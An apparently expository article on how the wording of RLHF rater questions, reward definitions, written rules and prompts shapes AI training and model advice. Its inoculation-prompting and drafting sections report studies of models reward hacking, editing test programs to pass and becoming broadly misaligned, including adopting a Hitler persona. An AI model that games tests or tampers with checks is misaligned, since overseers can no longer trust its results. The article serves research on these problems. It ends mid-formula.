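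In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a grid, in which a vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. Because the researchers had taught the scoring, they knew what participants were supposed to value and could study how people turned those values into a choice.

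A training algorithm has to assume some rule for that step, called a preference model. The most common one, partial return, counts only the points earned along the way. Suppose the destination is six moves away. One route goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, and the other goes three moves straight towards the destination. The coin route earns −1 points and the direct route −3, a difference of 2, so the model predicts that people will choose the coin route 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%, of the time.

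Another model uses regret, the amount by which a route falls short of the best possible play. The vehicle can still finish with 44 points after the direct route, but with only 40 after the coin route. The coin route is therefore 4 points worse, and the model predicts that people will choose it just 2% of the time. If raters judge by regret while the algorithm assumes partial return, it will interpret their choices incorrectly. It may infer that driving towards the destination is valuable in itself, or that people dislike coins.

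One experiment varied only the question people were asked, with nine people in each group. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, and the effect was small but statistically significant. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers slightly towards regret, but this effect was not statistically significant. People's choices in other experiments were already fairly close to regret without any prompting, which may have left little room for the question to shift them.

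A further experiment, with ten people in each group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. A sensible decision could now turn out badly, so the researchers could separate regret from a third preference model, change in expected return, which also gives a route credit for where it happened to end. They hoped to move people towards that model by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?", but the question had no significant effect in that direction and instead moved people significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making, which was meant to move people towards regret, again had no significant effect. The researchers had chosen the questions for the original experiment by ranking candidates and voting, so even careful designers may be unable to predict a question's effect.

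The choice of question also affected what the algorithm learned. In the game without tunnels, both altered questions led to reward functions that produced near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. In the game with tunnels, one altered question helped and the other had mixed results. These results are weaker evidence than the shifts in people's answers, because the researchers judged them from plotted curves without a statistical test.

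Training people to apply a preference model usually had a larger effect than rewording the question, but it could also make the learned objective worse. People trained to use partial return followed it closely but agreed with it only moderately, with an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret among those trained to use regret. The partial-return group's answers fitted the algorithm's assumption better than untrained people's answers did, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns.

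Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how raters express their values, without changing the values themselves, so that the answers match what the algorithm assumes. Someone worried about framing effects wants to remove the influence of wording. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" mean different things, and a rater can reasonably answer differently when asked about each. The developer has to choose what to ask about, and it makes sense to choose what the algorithm assumes the answer measures. If two versions of a question mean the same thing, the developer doesn't have that reason to prefer the answers to one of them.

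Steering is also safer in a game with known scores. Nobody has taught the raters of a language model what they should value, so a developer cannot check whether a new question has helped them express their values or suppressed some of those values. Suppose raters compare two ways for an agent to repair a company's database, and one is faster but leaves the system harder to maintain. If the form asks only about immediate outcomes, the data will omit the raters' objection to the faster repair. This problem mostly affects tasks with several steps, because the preference models largely coincide when raters compare single replies, as they usually do for language models.

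Which question to ask raters depends partly on why the developer is consulting them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority of their own over what the system should do. A developer might ask the first group which answer better fits the company's guidelines, the second which answer they find more acceptable, if it wants evidence about public opinion, and the third which answer the system should give. The article also discusses reminding raters of what qualifies them to judge and telling them how their answers will be used. Such information can also change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed a system would learn from them.

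The layout of a form can change how raters label items even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. When both labels were on one screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. When raters labelled a whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language, the figures were 33.5% and 54.4%. Reversing those two rounds gave 31.8% and 59.0%.

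Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. Agreement between the classifiers' predictions about offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The layout with both labels on one screen produced the classifier that differed most from the rest. But classifiers did not perform better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to one layout. The experiment tested layout and order, and its classifiers were much smaller than current language models, but it does show that a form's design can affect a system trained on the answers.

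### How a wording effect becomes part of the reward

Statisticians call the usual formula for P, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the difference between the two answers' scores, a and b:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero for an even split, positive when most raters prefer A and negative when most prefer B. During training, each recorded choice carries a penalty of −ln(the probability that the model gave to that choice). If a share s of raters chose A, the average penalty is

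−s ln P − (1 − s) ln(1 − P)

which is smallest when P equals s. A reward model that can fit the data freely will therefore set the difference in scores equal to the log-odds of the split it was trained on.

Suppose a wording adds d to the log-odds of choosing A. The raters' choices then imply a score difference of a − b + d, which the model fits. Its formula has terms for the answers' scores but none for the question's wording, so d becomes part of the reward.

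The original disease problem shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose raters compare a cautious plan with a gamble and split as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. With the gain wording, 72% choose the cautious plan, and its score is ln(0.72 / 0.28), or 0.94, above the gamble's. With the loss wording, 22% choose it, and its score is 1.27 below the gamble's. If half of the raters see each wording and the developer pools their answers, 47% choose the cautious plan. The difference is then −0.12, so the reward model treats the two plans as almost equally good.

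This near-tie hides a conflict. A split of 47% could also come from raters who see little difference between the plans, or from two groups of nearly equal size with firm, opposing preferences. The reward model would learn the same −0.12 in each case, although a developer would have reason to treat the cases differently. The developer can tell that wording is responsible only by recording which wording each rater saw.

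Training the system against these scores can enlarge the gap. In the standard method, the developer sets a number, β, for how strongly to penalise the system for drifting from its starting point. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are multiplied by

e^((a − b) / β)

If a system starts with even odds between the cautious plan and the gamble, and β is 1, it chooses the cautious plan 72% of the time after training on the gain wording and 22% after training on the loss wording, the same rates as the raters. If β is 0.5, the figures become 87% and 7%. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the system follows the scores more closely, including the part that came from the question's wording.

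Some wording effects cancel when raters compare answers. If a warmly worded question raises raters' opinion of every answer by the same amount, d, then two answers with scores a and b still differ by (a + d) − (b + d) = a − b. The effect doesn't cancel if the developer compares separate ratings collected with different questions. An old model rated with the warm question may then look better than a new model rated with a neutral one.

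A question can also favour whichever answer appears first, as in Schoch and colleagues' example about sentence A. If the developer always puts the new model's answer first, the reward model can learn to reward the new model's style because of this advantage. Randomising the positions mostly solves this. Suppose answer A's real advantage is 1.0 in log-odds and the first position adds 0.5. Raters choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, which gives an advantage of 0.94, close to the real value. Large position effects still make answers look more alike than they are. If the first position adds 2, the same calculation gives an advantage of only 0.45.

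Randomising positions does not help when the wording favours a property of the answers, as the gain wording favours caution. Every cautious answer gains d over every risky one, wherever it appears on the page. The reward model can easily fit this by adding d to the score of anything cautious, and it may apply the same bonus to requests that no rater saw. Comparisons between two cautious answers stay the same because both receive the bonus, so a developer who compares only similar answers will miss the bias.

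Wording can change the result most when raters are almost evenly split, which is common when the comparison depends on values. A wording change that adds 0.5 to the log-odds turns an even split into a 62% majority but moves a 95% majority only to 97%. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' view that comparisons with clear differences in quality are fairly safe.

More elaborate statistical models can correct for some problems with raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, describes a common version that multiplies a − b by a number for how reliably each rater follows the scores to get the log-odds. This helps with careless raters, whose choices are closer to chance, but it cannot represent a wording effect. If two answers have equal scores, a − b is zero, so the model predicts an even split whatever the rater's number is.

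A model that also includes a term for the wording can do better if different raters saw different wordings. For the disease problem, it would estimate an underlying difference of −0.16, with the gain wording adding 1.11 and the loss wording subtracting 1.11. But −0.16 is only the midpoint between two conflicting results, and does not show what raters would choose after seeing both descriptions. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly object to relying on richer models of noise. An extra term can describe how answers vary without showing whether the raters had a preference to begin with.

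### Why the usual checks can miss the problem

Raters may not notice when the data misrepresents their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of those comparisons, the next page showed the answer the rater had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Raters did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. This was not a framing study, since the wording of the question and answers stayed the same.

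Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some participants praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. The page did not show the two answers side by side, which made the change harder to spot. The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong or that a different question would have altered them. But it weakens one possible safeguard, asking raters to explain their choices, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference.

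Wu also tested whether errors in the data would show up in a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Swapping 10% of the training labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed 40% of the small model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the widest gaps.

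Wording effects are likely to be concentrated in those close comparisons too, but they are harder to detect than random swaps. Random errors weaken the signal, and enough of them will lower accuracy. A wording effect shifts choices in a consistent direction, which the reward model can learn. If the developer uses the same form to collect the training and test comparisons, the model will predict the distorted choices correctly. In the disease example, a model trained on the gain wording would rank the cautious plan higher and agree with 72% of new raters who saw that wording. It would agree with only 22% of raters who saw the loss wording, and the developer would have to test the model on their choices to discover this.

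## Writing the objective as rewards, rules and training instructions

A developer can write the objective down as a numerical reward, a rule or an instruction in the training data instead of collecting comparisons. The system being trained then receives the description, and two versions that look alike to a person may affect it differently. Developers can work out mathematically which changes to a reward matter, but they have to run experiments to find out which changes in wording do.

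### Rewards that look equivalent

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, by trying to maximize its return, which is the total reward from one attempt at a task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step. A 3-step route scores 7 and an 8-step route scores 2. A developer who prefers encouragement to punishment turns the penalty into a bonus of 1 point per step. The routes now score 13 and 18, so a robot maximizing its score would take the longer one. With no limit on the number of steps, it would never arrive. The change added 2 points per step, or 6 points for the short route and 16 for the long one. It would not have affected the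 robot's choice if every trip had the same number of steps.

The developer could have used a positive version with the same goal. If trips are limited to 10 steps, the robot can earn 1 point for each step it leaves unused. The routes then score 17 and 12, and a robot that never arrives scores 0 instead of −10. Every total is 10 points higher than under the original penalty.

Developers also add rewards along the way, because a robot paid only on arrival may take a long time to find its destination by chance. This is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

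F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, assigns each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel except at the two ends, leaving γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first state does not depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(last state) approaches zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount.

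For the robot, let γ be 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the destination. If it starts 3 steps away, both routes gain 0 − (−3) = 3 points, which brings their scores to 10 and 5. Suppose the developer instead gives 3 points for each step towards the destination and forgets to deduct 3 for each step away. The robot then earns 3 points and loses 2 each time it steps away and back, so it can keep gaining points by going back and forth forever.

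If a task can end, the potential must also be zero in every state where it can end, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Suppose the robot can give up for 0 points or travel 12 steps to the destination, a trip worth −2 points. It should give up. But if its potential stays at −12 after it gives up, shaping adds 12 points to the trip and none to giving up, so the robot makes the trip. If the potential is set to zero after giving up, shaping adds 12 points to both options, and giving up is again the better choice.

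*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states that, apart from rescaling, the potential form is the only safe one for a developer who assumes nothing about the task. A developer who knows that every trip has the same length can safely add a constant too. Extensions of the theorem also need checking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a safe form, and others showed in 2022 that it could change the best policy.

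These results concern the best possible policy. A system with limited training may behave differently under two equivalent rewards, because the choice of potential affects how fast it learns. Rescaling also matters in RLHF, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### A training formula with a reference point

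*KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a training method that builds ideas from prospect theory into its formula. The method needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs of answers.

The method starts from r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give an answer than it was before training. It compares r with a reference point, z, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the value of an answer as

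λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if it is desirable

λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and training tries to raise these values. With β and the weights set to 1, moving a desirable answer from the reference point to 1 above it adds 0.23 to its value. Moving it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.07, so training gains little from pushing a good answer further. A developer can imitate loss aversion by making λ_U larger than λ_D. The weights also have a more ordinary use, which *SLIME* (2026) describes: they compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

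Despite its name, the method does not correct framing effects in raters. Its reference point depends on the model's drift, not on how raters saw the question, so any wording effect in the labels still reaches the model.

In the original experiments, KTO did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single formula is best everywhere. Later comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model, support that conclusion. *Bathys* (2026) tested both on 200 difficult web-search questions. For a model with 9 billion parameters, KTO raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. For a model three times as large, KTO reached 66.5% and DPO 63.5%, but this six-question difference could be chance. On programming problems, *Function-Level Execution Feedback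 for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the two scored almost the same, with 82.3% for KTO and 81.7% for DPO on one benchmark, and 13.8% and 14.2% on a harder one.

KTO and DPO use different training data as well as different objective functions, so better results from KTO are weak evidence that imitating human attitudes to gains and losses improves a model.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

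No theorem shows which rewordings of a rule written in words are safe. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose requirements that a program can check, so that they could change the wording while keeping the task and the test fixed. They gave models 100 short requests and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered each version three times. The table shows how often 11 models complied.

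| Wording of the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |

The clumsy double negative in the last row did as well as the plain instruction, so negation alone cannot explain the differences. Some positive wordings also did badly. In a second experiment with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the plain instruction but 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". In both experiments, the best results came from wordings that contained the phrase "exactly N words". A familiar phrase may matter more than whether a rule is worded positively, but the experiments changed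 several features at once, so they cannot confirm this.

All five human judges agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but this wording lowered the models' compliance by 12 points. The wording "Use no word count except N" also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24% of the pairs of models that had a clear order switched places.

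Whether positive wording works best depends on the requirement. When models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with "avoid". When they had to produce data in a strict format, "avoid" did best, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive instruction. This evidence therefore doesn't support a general policy of always writing rules positively.

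The experiments used short answers, and the researchers had at least one of the strongest models, GPT-5.5, answer without reasoning first. Reasoning may help models follow prohibitions. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain forbidden words. In one condition, the small model gpt-oss-20b succeeded 92.3% of the time with reasoning and 82.5% without it. Both figures are far above the 24.7% it achieved without reasoning when it wasn't told which words to avoid.

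Prohibitions may also seem harder to follow than they are because people usually prohibit things that a model tends to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that compliance with programming rules was 9.3 points lower when the rules went against a model's default behavior. Positive rules seemed easier to follow than negative ones, but a fair test would need to give models both versions of the same rule.

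Broad principles raise the same problem. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers by written principles and learns from those judgements. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had a small model, Llama-3-8B, use each of 185 principles to choose between pairs of answers from 1,800 conversations. The odds that the model's choice matched the human one were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones. The paper describes this as "27% more likely", which overstates the difference. If the model matched human choices 55% of the time with a negative principle, it would match them about 61% of the time with a positive one.

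Training produced the opposite pattern. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and compared its answers with those of the original model. Eight of the ten principles on which it did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. But the negative principles were often specific, such as those about medical advice, while many positive ones concerned broad ideas such as human rights. The training conversations were also about avoiding harm. The researchers labelled existing principles and did not write each one both positively and negatively, so neither result isolates the effect of wording.

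*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are the better foundation because someone can check each one with a yes or no. That is an advantage of specific rules, whether they are worded as prohibitions or as positive instructions. The positive instruction "Answer using exactly eight words" is easy to check, but the prohibition "do not be unfair" is not.

### Rules that allow several readings

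AI companies also publish model specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. The same wording can lead to different behaviour if readers interpret it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They measured how much the answers from 12 models differed in the values they favoured.

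Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) checked samples of answers from the five OpenAI models in the test, which included o3 itself, against OpenAI's specification. All five models failed in 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may conflict, and the researchers found examples. One principle is that the model should assume users mean well, while others restrict information that could be dangerous.

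The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.42). In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model provided it. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false. Another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. The specification needed to state whether an omission can count as an inaccuracy.

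Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to create conflicts, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Models may also disagree because of differences in training or ability. The method works well for finding passages to examine, but only rewriting a passage and repeating the test would show that its wording caused the disagreement.

### Permitting a behaviour during training

Training sometimes rewards behaviour that the developer does not want. For example, a coding model may learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the test instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Models trained on such narrow misbehaviour can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can try to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour.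 They remove the instruction before using the model.

Two groups introduced the method in 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then trained models on code with hidden security flaws. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misbehaviour on other subjects, but an instruction that only mentioned writing code did not help.

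In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models in four settings. In one, they trained a model on conversations in which it praised users whose maths was always correct, which could also teach it to agree with wrong answers. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training generally worked best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Developers can use this pattern to choose between wordings, though it did not hold in the fifth case, where the model did not follow the instructions.

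The method can also work in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. Models learned to cheat with or without an instruction calling this acceptable, but those trained with the instruction scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

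They then tried giving the permission in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model agreed with this when questioned, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the permission. A model's agreement with a rule is therefore poor evidence of how the rule will affect later training.

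Inoculation prompting is not equivalence framing, because the added instruction changes what the training example means. A model that cheats is following an instruction only if it was given permission to cheat. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general.

The main danger of inoculation is that the model can still produce the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually reduced this to almost zero, but restoring the instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any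 unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in many cases, although results varied widely between training runs. This is close to the reverse of a framing effect, because two instructions with opposite meanings can produce the same behaviour.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found that negating an inoculation instruction often still triggered misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers one explanation. It compared the model's internal activity under different prompts and found that a prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly when the activity was closer to that under the original instruction. Similarity between the text of the prompt and the original instruction predicted the effect less well.

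Dubiński and colleagues found smaller problems when training was closer to how companies use the method. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then restored the inoculation instruction and asked about other subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In the second case, neither a harmless variant of the instruction nor an opposite instruction triggered any misaligned answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, where Anthropic researchers had reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude.

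### Drafting an objective

Before adopting a rule, a developer can write it as both a duty and a prohibition and look for cases where the two versions give different results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests the pair "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" and calls them logically equivalent, but a few cases show that they are not.

| What the assistant does | "Be honest" | "Do not deceive users" |
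|---|---|---|
| Helps a user write a false excuse to an employer | Probably a breach | Allowed, since the employer is not the user |
| Answers a tax question but leaves out a deadline the user will miss | Probably a breach | Unclear |
| Openly refuses to answer any question | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows a gap in both versions. An assistant can obey almost any prohibition by refusing every request, so the objective must also require it to help. Other useful cases involve people the rule does not mention, omissions, and ways to satisfy a measurement without doing the task.

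The developer should decide what ought to happen in each case before testing any model, then write a rule that covers those decisions. Such a rule might read, "Do not state or imply anything you believe is false, either to users or on their behalf. Mention facts that would clearly change the decision a user is asking about. You may decline to answer if you make it clear that you are declining."

Several people should next apply the draft to the cases without consulting each other. If they disagree about what it requires, the wording is unclear. If they agree but the model behaves differently, the model isn't following the draft, and the developer can try other wordings with the same meaning. The developer should run each case several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the wording stays the same.

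Revising a rule can break cases it used to get right, even when its total score improves. If a rule gives the right result in 31 of 40 cases, and a new version corrects 6 of the 9 failures but breaks 5 of the successes, the score rises only to 32. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) guards against this by showing the model that revises a principle both the failures to correct and the successes to preserve. Keeping some cases aside until the end also helps, since a rule revised repeatedly against the same 40 may work only for those.

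A developer can apply the same approach to rewards by calculating the return for finishing quickly, finishing slowly, giving up, going in circles and tampering with the test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show why tampering matters. They gave models arithmetic puzzles and rewarded them when a test program reported success. Because the models could edit the test, rewarding a pass was no longer the same as rewarding a correct answer. One model, first trained on examples of which about 1.2% involved cheating, went on to cheat in 96.3% of its final answers.

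If the developer uses inoculation prompting, the test cases should include the training instruction, its opposite, and harmless prompts that share some of its words. A model fails the test if it behaves well only when all of these are absent.

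## Using a model's advice and judgements

An overseer can ask a model whether to approve a release, and a developer can have one model grade another's outputs. Such a second opinion guards against framing effects only if the wording that sways the person does not sway the model in the same direction. Otherwise, the model's answer will tend to confirm the impression the wording made on the person.

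### Advice that changes with the wording

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* asked seven models to recommend yes, no or uncertain on 240 decisions about health, money, legal disputes, and education or work. The researchers wrote each decision with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. In one decision, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gave a 60% chance that this would lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gave a 40% chance that it would not.

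In 6,644 matched groups, the model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings 32.4% of the time. It switched between yes and no in only 42 groups, or 0.63%. The other 2,111 changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 of them, the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said no under the loss wording, and in 681 it said yes under the gain wording and was uncertain under the loss wording. Only 129 went the other way, so the loss wording nearly always made the advice more cautious in these cases. A test that counted only switches between yes and no would miss almost all of these changes, which matter in practice because an overseer might cancel a plan after a "no" but order more tests after an "uncertain".

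The models also rated the same action as riskier under the loss wording, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced which answer. They judged that answers to the loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and directed the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23).

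Outside an experiment, a user who mentions failure may be worried, which could justify more cautious advice. That worry is a weaker reason to rate the risk higher, since it does not make a startup more likely to fail.

### Canonicalization

The researchers tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 of the decisions rewritten to sound like ordinary conversation. One was canonicalization, or rewriting every input into one standard form before the model answers. Here the standard form stated both probabilities, so the startup had a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of not having one. The other was an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the user had described the outcome positively or negatively.

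| What the model received | Recommendations that differed |
|---|---|
| Gain wording and loss wording | 34.2% |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore framing | 22.8% |
| Both wordings after canonicalization | 6.7% |
| The same wording twice | 7.1% |

Canonicalization did so well partly because it made the two prompts identical. The gain and loss versions differed only in the sentence about probability, and canonicalization replaced both sentences with the same one. Any remaining disagreement was therefore the kind that appears whenever someone repeats a question. This makes canonicalization more dependable than an instruction, which relies on the model to correct itself. Canonicalization's success does not show that the model has become less sensitive to wording. The standard sentence always put success first, for example, and the researchers did not report results with failure first.

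It is also harder to apply outside an experiment. The researchers knew where the probability was in each prompt and what its complement was. A deployed system would have to find the probability in a user's own words, and some outcomes, such as a model's refusals, have no simple complement.

Consistent advice can still be bad. For example, a model that replied "uncertain" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Most of the 240 decisions included no information about what the user wanted or how much they stood to gain, so the researchers could not judge which recommendations were right.

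### Sure options and gambles

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four choices like the one in the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble kept either everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of keeping everything was 1 in 3 in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two. Every scenario appeared in both a gain and a loss wording.

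Before choosing, a model could read some of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The table shows the difference between wordings in how often models chose the safe option, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
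| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every gap was larger than the 22 points that people show on average in studies modelled on the disease problem. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But the researchers could be confident for only two of the 18 that the gap was under 10 points, which they had chosen in advance as small enough to matter little.

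The framing gap may have narrowed for reasons other than the amount of information, so this result doesn't show that more information protects models from framing. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the prompt also changed format when cards became available, which may explain part of the drop between no cards and two. Most cards also gave reasons against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, so these reasons mainly affected choices under the loss wording. That would have narrowed the gap even if the models were just as sensitive to framing. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so reading them was a little like seeing a two-sided display. An experiment with cards balanced between the two options would help separate these explanations.

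The size of the gap also depended on small changes to the text. Most of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after reading cards came from one version of the outbreak scenario, in which 400 people "will die for certain". Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. Across paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

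The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students. When students opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under the gain wording and 49% under the loss wording, a gap of 20 points. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after all four, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a gap of more than 10 points. The students chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer as the survey went on. They also saw the gain-worded scenarios first and saw each subject in only one wording. The comparison therefore cannot show that reading cards made the students less sensitive to framing.

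### Do reasoning models resist framing?

None of those six models reasoned at length before answering. Models trained to do so looked much steadier in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between bets. A typical bet offered a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the bet with the highest average payoff, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models. Gain and loss framing barely affected the reasoning models, but it affected the conversational models more than it did people.

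Training in mathematics seems to explain much of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary versions of openly available models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning, and the math-trained versions consistently behaved more like the payoff-maximizing agent.

The way they measured framing makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. If p(gain) is the share of trials in which a model picks a certain bet in the gain version, and p(loss) is the share in the loss version, a pair of versions scores

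1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

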